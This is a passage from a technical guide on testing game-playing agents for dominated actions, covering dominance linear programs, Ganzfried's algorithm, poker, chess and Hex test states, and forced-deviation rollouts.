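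The tester can keep this solution as the comparator, the alternative strategy against which to judge the agent, and fix it before choosing the opponent. Only the sign of the optimum matters for deciding dominance, because its size depends on how the tester writes down the game. For example, listing column Q twice would double the optimum to 2/3 without making the agent any worse. To find the largest possible loss against a single opponent strategy, the tester can keep the constraints and maximise the advantage in one column at a time.

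Conitzer and Sandholm use a different program for strict dominance. They add a constant to make all payoffs positive, then find the smallest total probability that still matches s in every column. If that total is below 1, assigning the remaining probability to any action makes the alternative strictly better than s in every column. For the PSQ agent, adding 2 to every payoff raises both the value of the game and the agent's payoff in each column to 2. Matching that payoff takes a total probability of exactly 1, so the PSQ agent is weakly but not strictly dominated.

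Both programs need a list of pure strategies, which is impractical for most game trees. Even in Leduc hold'em, at least one player has 468 or more information sets with at least two actions at each, so that player has more than 10¹⁴⁰ pure strategies.

For two-player games with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they knew or did, the sequence form avoids this problem. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel introduced it in 1994. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions instead of one for each complete plan, so the number of variables grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree.

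The same dominance test applies here. Among strategies that never earn less than s against any opponent, it finds the one with the largest advantage over s against a single opponent who plays every available action with positive probability, such as a uniformly random one. Because that opponent sometimes plays every move that could reveal a difference, the advantage is positive exactly when the alternative weakly dominates s. Linear programming duality reduces the requirement of never earning less than s to a manageable number of inequalities.

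### Testing one action at one information set

A developer can't tell which decision to fix just from knowing that a whole strategy is dominated. Dominance is hard to define for a single action because the action's payoff depends on what both players do afterwards. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, considers several definitions before choosing one.

The simplest definition of a dominated action, which Ganzfried used in 2019, requires every ending after the better action to give the player a higher payoff than every ending after the worse one. His new example shows that this is too demanding. A fair coin lands out of player 1's sight. Once player 2's dominated replies are removed, one action gives player 1 either 100 or −100, depending on the coin, and another gives −50 either way. The first action averages 0, so player 1 should always prefer it. The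 2019 definition doesn't count the second action as dominated, because the first can end in −100, which is less than −50. Gambit, the game theory program, did not identify it as dominated either. Ganzfried keeps the 2019 definition as a quick first filter.

Comparing whole strategies causes a different problem. Suppose an action counts as strictly dominated when some strategy that avoids it does better than every strategy that plays it, against every opponent. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 can end the game immediately, in which case all of player 2's strategies earn nothing. The silly guess therefore never counts as strictly dominated, although it is worse whenever player 2 gets to guess. The alternative strategy might also do better simply because the agent's earlier choices keep it from reaching the information set.

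Ganzfried's final definition deals with both by making everyone play towards the information set. Action a is strictly dominated at information set I if there is a strategy that

- always plays to reach I,
- never plays a there, and
- earns more than every strategy that always plays to reach I and then plays a,

against every opponent strategy that avoids blocking the way to I wherever it has that choice. For weak dominance, the alternative must earn at least as much in all these comparisons, and more against at least one opponent strategy. The alternative may randomise at I, so mixtures count as dominators.

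### The algorithm

Ganzfried's algorithm tests one action at a time with up to four linear programs, written in the sequence form.

1. Compute the most the player can guarantee without the action, against a hostile opponent. Call this the floor of the alternatives.
2. Compute the most the action could earn if the opponent cooperated. Call this the ceiling of the action. The program treats both players as one decision-maker, so it doesn't need to find an equilibrium.
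3. If the floor of the alternatives is higher than the ceiling of the action, the action is strictly dominated. If it is lower, the action isn't dominated. Either way, stop.
4. If they are equal, take the alternatives that still guarantee the floor and compute the most any of them could earn with a cooperative opponent.
5. Compute the least the action could earn if everything went wrong, including the player's own later choices. If the result of step 4 is higher, the action is weakly dominated. If the two are equal, it isn't dominated.

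Applying this to player 1's moves in the three-move game gives:

| Move tested | Floor of the alternatives | Ceiling of the move | Ceiling of the alternatives | Floor of the move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | – | – | strictly dominated |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | weakly dominated |
| c | 0 | 1 | – | – | not dominated |

If the opponent sees which action the player chose, a single opponent strategy can be generous after the action being tested and hostile after the alternatives. Dominance has to hold against that strategy too, so the test compares the worst case for the alternatives with the best case for the action.

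This is why the algorithm requires publicly observable actions: players must always see each other's actions, though not necessarily each other's cards. It also requires two players and perfect recall, but the game doesn't have to be zero-sum. Poker and open-bid auctions qualify, but Goofspiel doesn't because its bids are simultaneous, and neither do versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex with hidden moves.

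Ignoring this condition gives wrong answers. In RPSQ, player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's move. The floor of the alternatives to Q is 0 and the ceiling of Q is 1, so the algorithm would wrongly classify Q as undominated. For a game this small, the matrix program above gives the right answer. Ganzfried leaves open how hard the problem is for general game trees with hidden actions or players who forget.

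### Which opponents reach the information set

The definition also needs care when players hold private cards. In Kuhn poker, for example, a tester might ask whether player 2 should ever fold the Queen to a bet. Read literally, Ganzfried's definition covers only opponents who always play towards this decision, so player 1 must bet every Jack and every King. Calling then breaks even on average, while folding loses one chip, so folding is strictly dominated under this reading. Yet player 2's only equilibrium strategy folds the Queen to a bet two thirds of the time, and folding is better than calling against an opponent who bets only Kings.

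Gibson's definition of a strictly dominated action avoids this, because it includes opponents who reach the information set only with strong cards. Gibson also counts only the payoffs from that information set onwards. Ganzfried uses total payoffs over the whole game, which can include payoffs from when the player holds other cards. In the linear programs, a possible large payoff with a different hand could raise the upper bound enough that the programs miss a dominated action.

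The constraints as printed are also too strict, because they set the probability of every opponent sequence to zero unless it lies on a path to the information set. Taken literally, this would rule out the opponent's later replies, and the program would often have no solution. An implementation should restrict only choices made before the information set.

In two-player card games, a tester could make the comparison hand by hand, a variation proposed here and not taken from these papers. The tester computes the most the tested action could earn against each hand the opponent might hold, then looks for a single alternative plan that guarantees at least as much against every hand and more against at least one. In Kuhn poker, folding the King loses one chip against either card, while calling wins two, so folding is dominated. Folding the Queen also loses one chip, but calling loses two against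 the King, so folding isn't dominated.

### How much dominance poker contains

Ganzfried tested his approach on a simplified form of no-limit Texas hold'em, which players use when their stacks are small compared with the compulsory opening bets, called blinds. The player in the small blind posts 100 chips and then either folds or bets everything. The player in the big blind posts 200 and, if the small blind bets, either folds or calls. There are 169 strategically different starting hands.

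With stacks of eight big blinds, removing strictly dominated actions settled 85 of the 169 hands for the small blind and 99 for the big blind. A second round removed nothing more. With stacks of five big blinds, elimination took five rounds:

| Round | Hands settled, small blind | Hands settled, big blind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 129 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Still undecided | 25 | 16 |

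With four big blinds, elimination solved the whole game in four rounds, and with three it took only two.

Comparing endings would have found no dominated actions here. Folding a pair of aces in the small blind loses 100 chips, while betting everything can lose 1,600 in the eight-blind game, so the older definition doesn't count even folding the best starting hand as dominated. The newer results suggest that Ganzfried's earlier pessimism about dominated actions in large games came largely from his definition, at least where the betting is short.

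These results concern strict dominance. Ganzfried says that also removing weakly dominated actions brought no benefit in this game, so the experiment doesn't show how common purely weak dominance is. Some of the big blind's hands remained undecided, which implies that Ganzfried allowed the small blind to fold some hands. If the small blind had to bet everything whenever that action remained available, the big blind would face one known strategy and could settle every hand except exact ties.

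A tester shouldn't treat all these removals as errors. The small blind's first-round removals hold against any opponent. But Ganzfried made them before testing the big blind's actions, so even the big blind's first-round removals may hold only against a small blind that avoids its own dominated actions. Later removals depend on further assumptions about both players.

Giving up an action that is removed only in a later round of elimination can reduce a player's winnings. This happened in Gibson's Kuhn poker tournament when a player gave up betting the Queen against the random player, who still made the obvious blunders.

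### From actions back to strategies

Gibson proves that a strategy is weakly dominated if it sometimes reaches an information set and plays a weakly dominated action there. The idea of the proof is to copy the agent's strategy until it would play the dominated action there, then follow the dominating plan instead. The new strategy never does worse than the agent's, and it does better against some opponent.

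The same proposition covers strictly dominated actions, but a strategy that includes one is in general still only weakly dominated. If an opponent never lets the agent reach the information set, the strategy and the one that dominates it earn exactly the same. So although zero exploitability guarantees that a whole strategy is not strictly dominated, the strategy can still include strictly dominated actions. Player 2's plan to answer a with d and c with f in the three-move game is an example.

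A strategy can be dominated without containing a dominated action, so the converse of Gibson's result is false. In one of his examples, player 1 makes two choices in a row. Playing b and then e always earns one point less than playing a and then e. Yet neither b nor e is dominated, even weakly, because the value of each depends on the other choice and on the opponent. Testing actions one at a time would therefore miss this flaw, which the program for whole strategies would detect.

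### Errors in the dominance check

Many testers compare actions in pairs, for instance by checking whether one action always has a higher estimated value than another. This can miss a dominated action, as a small game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows. The agent has three actions, with payoffs of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) against the opponent's two moves. Neither of the first two actions dominates the third, but choosing between them with a coin flip gives an average payoff of 2 against either move, so this mixture strictly dominates the third.

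Conitzer and Sandholm show that pairwise checks are enough when every payoff in the matrix is 0 or 1, because any pure strategy that a mixture weakly dominates is then also weakly dominated by a pure strategy. This covers games that end in a win or a loss and involve no luck. With shuffled cards or dice, the entries become average payoffs and the result no longer applies. A developer may also want the simplest dominating strategy as an explanation, but finding the one that mixes the fewest pure strategies is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works for all games.

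Testers also commonly mistake a tie for dominance. Some researchers use a looser notion, very weak dominance, which only requires that the alternative never do worse, so two actions with identical payoffs dominate each other. Before calling an action an error, a tester should identify a specific exposing move and confirm that the dominance gap is positive.

Estimated payoffs cause the opposite problem, because even tiny errors break exact ties. In RPSQ, R and Q tie in three columns. If a test estimates every payoff by simulation, with small independent errors, R comes out ahead of Q in all three columns only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the tester would wrongly conclude that R doesn't dominate Q. Calculating payoffs from the rules is better. If that isn't possible, the tester should ignore differences smaller than the estimation error and count one action as better only when the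 gap is much larger than that error.

The training reward may also differ from the payoff the developers care about. Gibson mentions poker programs whose designers altered the payoffs to produce more aggressive play, and which could beat top professionals at two-player limit hold'em. Bonuses for acting randomly also alter the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent trained with a constant bonus of this kind converges to an equilibrium of a different game, whose payoffs include the bonus.

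The effect can be large. Suppose a weakly dominates b, these are the agent's only actions, and the opponent plays the exposing move with probability q. If τ is the weight on the randomness bonus, the agent maximises its training reward by playing b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(q × gap/τ)).

In a constructed case with a gap of 1, q = 0.05 and τ = 0.05, an agent that has learned the optimal policy for its training reward still plays b in about 27% of its games. A tester should calculate dominance with the intended payoff, then check separately whether the training reward explains the behaviour.

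Repeated elimination is a further source of error. For strict dominance, the order of removal makes no difference to what remains. For weak dominance it can change the answer completely, as this zero-sum adaptation of a matrix from Conitzer and Sandholm shows. The numbers are player 1's payoffs:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 wants these numbers to be low, so L weakly dominates both M and R. If the tester removes M first, U weakly dominates D in the remaining game. If the tester removes R first, D weakly dominates U. In the full game, neither U nor D is dominated, because U is better against opponents who mistakenly play R and D is better against those who mistakenly play M.

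Eliminating dominated strategies in one particular order is easy, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether some order would remove a given strategy is NP-complete for two-player games in general, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. For testing, it is best to stop after one round, with every opponent strategy still in the game. A tester who goes further should record the order and report the assumption behind each later verdict, such as "dominated if the opponent never plays M".

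### Bad play that isn't dominated

Some foolish actions aren't dominated, so dominance tests miss them. Farina gives an example from Miltersen and Sørensen, a version of Guess-the-Ace in which player 1 can choose to give player 2 the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace of spades is still silly, but it is no longer dominated. If player 1 gives the money after a wrong guess of the ace of spades but not after the other wrong guess, the silly guess always earns $1,000, while the sensible guess earns about $981 on average.

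No one would expect such a gift, because giving the money away is itself strictly dominated for player 1. If a tester admits only opponents who never do it, the silly guess is again dominated. This restriction is reasonable as long as the report on the agent states it. If the tester allows every opponent, the most they can say is that the guess relies on a very unlikely kind of gift.

Ganzfried defines a mistake as an action that is not played in any equilibrium, which gives a different set of bad actions. To check whether an action is a mistake in a two-player zero-sum game, a tester can solve the game, then maximise the action's probability over all strategies that guarantee the game's value. The action is a mistake if the maximum is zero. For Q in RPSQ the maximum is 1/3, so Q is not a mistake.

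Mistakes were much more common than dominated actions in his experiments. In random zero-sum games with 50 strategies per player, about half of the strategies were mistakes and none were dominated. In a version of Kuhn poker with 100 cards, 186 of the 800 actions were mistakes and only five were dominated, although he was still using the older definition.

Mistakes are less useful here, though. If an agent gives a mistake positive probability in actual play, its strategy can't belong to any equilibrium, so its exploitability is already above zero. A mistake can also be the right move against a weak opponent, as betting the Queen was in Gibson's tournament.

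To count weakly dominated actions as mistakes, Ganzfried defines a strong mistake as an action that has zero probability in every undominated equilibrium. His procedure starts with all strategies that guarantee the value of the game and keeps those that earn the most against a fixed opponent who plays every action with positive probability, such as a uniformly random one. It then maximises the probability of the action being tested over the remaining strategies. In RPSQ, only the RPS agent remains, so the procedure correctly identifies Q as a strong mistake.

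The procedure can also flag a reasonable action, because it tests actions against only one random opponent. If U's payoff against R in the matrix above were 2 instead of 1, U would earn 2/3 against a uniformly random opponent and D would earn 1/3, so the procedure would discard D and report it as a strong mistake. Yet D does better than U against M, and D together with L is an undominated equilibrium. Testers should therefore use the dominance program to check any action the procedure flags.

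## Building test states where one action dominates another

A tester can get a state with a known dominated action in two ways. The first is to add a dominated action to the game before training, then check whether the trained agent still plays it. This requires control over training and several new runs, so it suits small games and questions about a training method. If the tester has an existing agent that is too expensive to retrain, the second way is to look for states in the agent's own game where dominance follows from the rules.

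### Planting copies of an action

This design is a proposal, not a published experiment. Take rock, paper, scissors and give the agent three copies of Rock. The duplicate pays exactly what Rock pays. The flawed copy pays 1 less than Rock, but only when the opponent plays an extra move called X. The always-worse copy pays 1 less than Rock whatever the opponent does. The agent's payoffs are:

| | against R | against P | against S | against X |
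|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flawed copy | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-worse copy | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The value of this game is still 0. An agent that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often earns 2 whenever the opponent plays X and averages 0 otherwise, so equilibrium opponents never play X.

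An agent has zero exploitability exactly when it plays Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, never plays the always-worse copy, and splits the remaining third in any proportion among Rock, the duplicate and the flawed copy. If it plays only the flawed copy in that remaining third, its average payoff against X falls from 2 to 5/3, but its exploitability is still zero.

The tester trains several agents from different random seeds, shuffling which network output stands for which copy, and compares the final probabilities:

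| Always-worse copy | Flawed copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| almost never played | played about as often as the duplicate | training sees a tie |
| almost never played | almost never played | training teaches the agent to avoid the flaw |
| almost never played | played less than the duplicate, but regularly | opponents played X too rarely to remove the flaw |
| played regularly | any frequency | training was too short, or the method keeps even strictly dominated actions |

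One training run isn't enough, because starting weights and luck decide how the agent splits its probability between Rock and the duplicate, which have identical payoffs. The spread of that split across seeds shows how much the probabilities of two tied actions can differ by chance. If the flawed copy and the duplicate are tied, each is equally likely to end training with the higher probability, and the duplicate would do so in all of ten runs only about once in a thousand experiments. The size of the difference also matters, because an agent with a small but consistent preference for the duplicate still plays the flawed copy.

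We can work out what multiplicative weights would do here. Suppose both players learn at the same rate, set to 1, in continuous time, and each starts with equal probabilities. Let x be the agent's probability on the flawed copy and y the opponent's probability on X. The log-odds of the duplicate against the flawed copy grow at rate y. Meanwhile the log of y falls at rate 2 − x, relative to the average log-probability of the opponent's other three moves. The flawed copy never overtakes Rock or the duplicate, so x is at most 1/3 and that rate is at least 5/3. Since y starts at 1/4, it follows that

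y ≤ 1 / (1 + 3e^(5t/3)).

The total area under this bound is 0.6 × ln(4/3), or about 0.173. The flawed copy's probability therefore stays at least e^(−0.173), or 84%, of the duplicate's, however long training lasts. The always-worse copy's probability is less than 1% of the duplicate's by time 5.

The always-worse copy also lets the tester estimate roughly how often the opponent played X during training. Under multiplicative weights, the average probability of X equals the log-odds of the duplicate against the flawed copy divided by the log-odds of the duplicate against the always-worse copy. If the final probabilities are 12% for the duplicate, 10.5% for the flawed copy and 0.1% for the always-worse copy, the opponent played X about 3% of the time on average. Neural networks follow this rule only loosely, so for them the estimate is an indication at best.

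Theorists have used similar copies to study learning rules. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* calls two strategies with identical payoffs twins, and simulates rock, paper, scissors with a "feeble twin" of Scissors that always earns slightly less. Under several learning rules that favour whichever strategy is rarer, exact twins end up equally common, and a small penalty on one shifts the balance only slightly. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that every deterministic learning rule in a broad class fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games. The design therefore needs an always-worse copy, because without one a tester might blame missing exposing moves for a flaw that the learning rule would have preserved anyway.

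The same design works in larger games. In poker, for example, the tester could add copies of "call" at a decision that equilibrium play reaches, and later offer the opponent a "surrender" action that pays the agent more than any normal ending. The flawed copy would pay one chip less after a surrender. The copies must look the same to the opponent, because they would no longer be interchangeable if the opponent could respond differently to each one.

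The design tests a training method in a modified game. An agent trained with the same method on the original game may have faced different opponents and may have different flaws.

### States where the rules prove dominance

In a large game, a linear program for dominance may be impractical, but a short argument from the rules can sometimes show whether one action dominates another in a single state. If the opponent sees the agent's move, the argument must show, as Ganzfried's algorithm requires, that the better action guarantees at least as much as the worse one could ever earn. Several familiar examples of bad play don't meet this condition.

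In poker, suppose the agent holds an unbeatable hand in the last betting round, the opponent has just checked, and both players have chips left. Checking wins the pot, or half of it if the opponent has an equal hand. Betting and then calling any raise earns at least as much against every hand, so betting weakly dominates checking. It earns more when an opponent with a worse hand calls, and that call exposes the mistake of checking. There may not be a single best bet size, because some opponents call only small bets, so the tester should compare checking with all bets combined.

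Folding an unbeatable hand to a bet is even worse because it is strictly dominated at that decision. Calling earns more than folding by at least half of what was in the pot before the bet, even if the hands tie.

Ganzfried also lists calling with the worst possible hand as a dominated action. This is true in Kuhn poker, where two players can't hold equal cards. But in Texas hold'em, an opponent may be bluffing with an equally weak hand, and then calling wins back half the pot. A test should include this example only if the visible cards rule out a tie.

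In ordinary hold'em, good opponents call some bets with worse hands because the agent might be bluffing, so measuring exploitability should reveal an agent that regularly checks an unbeatable hand. States where the agent holds such a hand are most useful for confirming that the test works.

**Second-price auctions.** Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth v to the agent, which considers a higher bid b. If the highest rival bid is below v, both v and b win at the same price. If it is above b, both lose. If it is between the two, b wins at a loss, while v loses and earns zero. A tie never makes b better than v, so bidding v weakly dominates bidding b.

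The proof requires a single auction in which the agent knows the item's value. In a repeated auction where bidders see past bids, a rival might respond to overbidding by bidding less in later auctions, so the example fails there.

In a drawn endgame, a chess player often prefers the move that sets the opponent more problems. This is sensible, but that move usually doesn't dominate a quieter one, because the opponent might also blunder after the quieter move. It dominates only if the quieter move rules out a win.

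In a constructed example, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Moving the king to e6 gives stalemate, an immediate draw. Moving it to c7 leaves Black two legal moves. Taking the pawn draws, but moving to f7 loses, because White can then move the king to d7 and promote the pawn. White can't lose to a bare king, so moving to c7 guarantees at least a draw and wins if Black moves to f7. Moving to c7 therefore weakly dominates moving to e6. The exposing move is Black's king to f7, and the dominance gap is half a point.

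White has six legal moves here, and all of them draw against perfect play. An agent that learned only from strong opponents would have little reason to prefer one to another, and exploitability and matches against perfect players can't distinguish between the moves in states like this.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. There are no draws. *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game* (Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues, 2007) calls a cell dead if the colour of a stone placed there can't affect the theoretical outcome. *Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2013) explains that filling a dead cell is equivalent to passing, and that an extra move never hurts. A player with a winning strategy therefore always has one that never fills a dead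 cell.

Filling a dead cell can't serve as a general example of a dominated action. Henderson and Hayward's definition of dominance compares results under perfect play, but an opponent might answer every useful move perfectly and then blunder after the agent fills a dead cell, which would make the wasted move the better one.

Filling a dead cell is a losing mistake when another move would force a win and filling the cell lets the opponent force one instead. A perfect opponent who reaches such a state will punish the mistake. If the agent can still force a win after filling the dead cell, the wasted move does no harm.

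Filling a dead cell can also be dominated when the agent is already losing. In a constructed example, it is the agent's turn and only three cells, c, d and e, are empty. The opponent needs either c or d to connect, the agent needs both, and e is dead. If the agent fills e, the opponent has to take c or d and wins. If the agent takes c, the opponent can still win by taking d, but loses by filling e, because the agent then takes d. So taking c weakly dominates filling e, even though a perfect opponent wins either way. This works only if the opponent can't avoid connecting after the agent fills the dead cell, which normally means that few empty cells are left.

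Hex still has good tools for building states. A cell is dead if it lies on no minimal path between two given points of a graph. Henderson and Hayward note that checking this is NP-complete for general graphs, but that its difficulty on Hex boards is unknown. In practice, programs look for known local patterns. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, add many patterns that let a program fill cells without changing who wins. *From Images to Connections* (2023) gives a fast algorithm that looks for dead cells only among the neighbours of recent moves.

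A tester shouldn't use simplified boards to label individual moves. Fabiano and Hayward warn that one kind of fill, which gives cells to both players at once, can turn a losing move into a winning one. This happens even on a 2×2 board, although the winner of the position stays the same.

### Published tests on constructed states

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output. They tested agents in Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen and earn points for serving soup. They had first tried pairing agents with real people, but human behaviour varied so much that useful results would have needed very large samples.

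Their suite has ten kinds of situation in three groups:

- In five, the kitchen is in an unusual state, such as having a finished soup left on a counter.
- In three, the agent has to adapt to what its partner is doing, for example by moving out of the way.
- In two, the partner stands still or acts randomly, so the agent needs to remember earlier behaviour to respond well.

Knott and colleagues discarded situations where the right response was unclear. They made several versions of each remaining situation, because details as minor as the position of an object on a counter can change what a trained agent does. They ran each test 50 times and averaged the success rates over four kitchen layouts.

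No trained agent scored above 65%. A hand-built planning program, run to check that the tests were reasonable, scored 86% on unusual kitchens, 95% on adapting to partners and 75% on the memory tests. Test scores and ordinary performance sometimes moved in opposite directions. Starting training games from positions that human players had reached raised test scores, but average reward with held-out partners stayed the same or fell.

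These aren't dominance tests, because the correct response is what a sensible person would do, and nobody has proved that it does at least as well as every alternative with every possible partner. For example, a strange partner might reward an agent for standing in the way. But the method carries over well to dominance testing, especially its use of several versions of each state and a reference program that ought to pass.

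A more recent benchmark, *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), gives language-model agents a written description of the kitchen and lets them request actions from each other. In one case, an agent with a pot and an oven must ask its partner, which has the chopping board, to prepare an ingredient. This case, too, tests cooperation rather than whether an agent avoids dominated actions. But because the state is text, a tester could write a test state directly.

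Another proposal is to test language models with the six-row game above. The tester would print the payoff table in the prompt with neutral names and ask the model to choose a row. The always-worse copy would show whether the model can read the table at all, and the flawed copy would show whether it takes account of a column that a sensible opponent would avoid.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, come closer to testing dominance. They studied agents trained to play Hex on a 9×9 board with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search. The main agent won 92% of its games as first player against MoHex, a strong Hex program. They tested nine board patterns, with 100 constructed boards for each. Seven patterns help a player connect. The other two involve dead cells and captured cells, which are not worth filling. One player effectively owns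 a captured cell already, because any opposing stone there can be made dead.

They placed each of the seven useful patterns on a board and connected it to the agent's edges. They then added a chain for the opponent that would win if the agent failed to respond, and enough random stones to make the position valid. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win. To test dead and captured cells, they let the agent play both sides to the end of the game, and found that it filled at least one such cell in 25% of the tests.

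That 25% isn't a rate of dominated play, because the training reward counted only wins and losses, so an agent that was already winning had no reason to finish quickly. In one position with three secure connections, the agent rated most moves above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Lovering and colleagues say that such moves aren't necessarily mistakes.

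Their other boards are better dominance tests. One move wins, and every other move lets the opponent win, so the alternatives are weakly dominated. But any competent opponent would punish these errors, so the agent's success on these boards is little evidence of whether it makes mistakes that good opponents wouldn't punish.

### Control states

An agent may choose the dominating action for a reason unrelated to dominance, such as a general preference for that kind of move. The best control is a second state that looks almost the same but where the other action dominates.

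Adding a white pawn on h5 and a black pawn on h7 to the chess example reverses which move is dominated. Moving the white king to e6 no longer gives stalemate, because Black can push the h7 pawn to h6. White then moves the king to f6, Black's only legal reply is king to d7, and White wins by moving the king to f7 and escorting the pawn to promotion. Moving the white king to c7 instead lets Black take the pawn and avoid losing. An agent that moves to e6 in both positions probably has a habit of protecting the pawn, and one that moves to c7 in both may be avoiding positions that resemble stalemate.

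For Hex, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) gives positions in which a particular intrusion into a common pattern is White's only winning move. It also identifies intrusions into the same patterns that are never worth choosing. A tester can use both to check whether an agent has learned when to intrude or only a blanket rule for or against intruding.

Reverse Hex, in which the player who connects their sides loses, is a control for the training method. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (2017) proves that filling a dead cell there is at least as good as any other move under perfect play, and *The combinatorial game theory of Reverse Hex* (2026) explains that the move works as a useful pass. If a method produces agents that treat dead cells the same way in both games, it probably isn't responding to the cells' value. The control requires training a second agent, and the theorem doesn't establish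 dominance against imperfect opponents.

Relabelling is a simpler check. The tester changes names or positions without changing the game, then sees whether the agent still makes the equivalent choice. This can mean swapping suits in poker, or renaming and reordering the options in a written test. The chess position can be reflected left to right, which puts the white king on e6, the pawn on d7 and the black king on d8, and makes king to d6 the stalemating move. If the agent avoids stalemate in one version and not the other, its choice depends on something irrelevant. Averaging over several versions gives a fairer measure of how often it chooses the dominated action.

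### Which states can occur

A test state should be reachable by legal play. This is easy to guarantee in Hex because stones never move or disappear. If the stone counts fit alternating turns and neither side has connected, the players could have placed the stones in any alternating order, since no earlier position could have contained a winning chain. In poker, the tester needs a legal betting history and cards that could all come from one deck. In chess, the safest approach is to keep a sequence of moves that leads to the position. The stalemate example can be reached from a position with White's king on d6, White's pawn on e6 and Black's king on d8. White pushes the pawn to e7, giving check, and Black moves the king to e8.

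A test state can be reachable by legal play but require moves the agent would never choose. Gibson's result, that playing a weakly dominated action makes the whole strategy weakly dominated, applies only if the agent's own choices sometimes lead to that state. The tester can check this by multiplying the agent's probabilities for its own actions on the path to the state, leaving out those of chance and the opponent. If the product is zero, no opponent can get this agent to the state. If it is positive but tiny, the flaw is real but will rarely matter unless something else, such as a person taking over a game midway, puts the agent there.

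This calculation should leave out the opponent's probabilities. Hidden flaws are likely in states that occur only after a strange move by the opponent, so removing those states as unrealistic would defeat the purpose of the test.

### Telling a flaw from unfamiliarity

An agent may play a dominated action because training gave it no reason not to, or because it has never seen a similar state and is choosing almost arbitrarily. These two causes need different remedies. Knott and colleagues' result with more varied starting positions suggests that at least some of their agents' failures came from unfamiliar states.

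A useful first check is to test the agent in equally unusual states where a wrong move loses against ordinary opponents. An agent that plays well there but chooses the dominated action in the test state probably isn't making that mistake just because the state is unusual.

Lovering and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect each pattern from the network's internal activity, then repeated this on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed random way. The difference in accuracy shows how much of the recognition depends on real Hex structure. The classifiers detected dead and captured cells less well than most other patterns, so poor recognition may explain part of that 25%, alongside the lack of any reward for finishing quickly. Classifier accuracy alone can't confirm this explanation, because a network may represent a pattern without using it to choose moves.

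Further training can separate the two causes more directly. In this proposed experiment, the tester makes two copies of the agent and trains both on games that often begin in the test state. One copy faces its usual opponents, and the other faces opponents who sometimes play the exposing move. If both copies come to play the dominated action less often, the agent mainly lacked experience of the state. If only the second copy does, the usual opponents didn't play the exposing move often enough for the agent to learn to avoid the action. If neither does, the extra training may have been too short, or the network may be unable to distinguish the state from others where the same action is good. The tester should repeat the experiment with several seeds, because the probabilities of tied actions can also drift by chance.

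## Making the opponent deviate and measuring the loss

After finding a state with a known dominated action, the tester measures how much the agent loses by taking it. Ordinary opponents may never make the move that exposes this loss, so the tester makes it for them and plays the game out from there.

### Forced-deviation rollouts

A rollout is a simulated continuation of a game from a given state. The procedure below is a proposal, not a published protocol.

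1. Save the state just before one of the opponent's decisions.
2. Force the opponent to make a particular legal move.
3. At the test decision, play the agent's dominated action, finish the game and record the payoff.
4. Go back to the saved state, reset the random seeds, force the same opponent move, play the dominating action and finish the game again.
5. Subtract the first payoff from the second, and average the difference over many seeds.
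6. Repeat all this for each of the opponent's other legal moves.

Sometimes the opponent can make the exposing move only after certain choices by the agent. In the chess example, Black can move the king to f7 only if White has avoided stalemate. The tester forces the move in that branch and lets the other branch end normally.

In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 may offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. An agent that guesses it is the ace of spades earns about $962 less per offer than one that guesses it is not. If the opponent makes an offer once in 1,000 games, the flaw costs only $0.96 per game, and the tester needs about 10,000 games to see ten offers. If the tester instead starts each game just after the offer, ten games are enough.

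The tester should report both numbers if possible. The $962 is the loss when an opponent exposes the flaw, while the $0.96 also depends on how often a particular group of opponents makes offers. If nobody knows how often real opponents will make the move that exposes the flaw, only the $962 is reliable.

Resetting the seeds gives both continuations the same luck, which usually makes the difference easier to measure. If A and B are the two payoffs, then

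Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

In a constructed example, the dominated action lowers the payoff by one chip, and the payoff of a single game has a standard deviation of 20 chips. With independent games, the tester needs about 6,300 games per action to detect the loss 80% of the time at the 5% level. If shared seeds raise the correlation between the two actions' payoffs to 0.995, about 30 pairs of games are enough.

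Shared seeds can also increase variance. In Guess-the-Ace, exactly one of the two guesses is right for any given deck, so the payoffs move in opposite directions and sharing the deck doubles the variance of their difference. Averaging over all 52 possible top cards is better here. Testers should check the correlation between payoffs before relying on shared seeds.

Several details can spoil the comparison:

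- **Hidden cards.** If the saved state includes the order of the deck, every rollout tests the same top card. One saved deck in 52 would make the silly guess look right every time. The tester should redraw whatever the agent can't see, keeping it consistent with what the agent has seen.
- **Random streams.** If one random number generator serves the dealer and both players, an extra move in one branch changes every later card. Separate generators for the dealer and each player reduce this problem.
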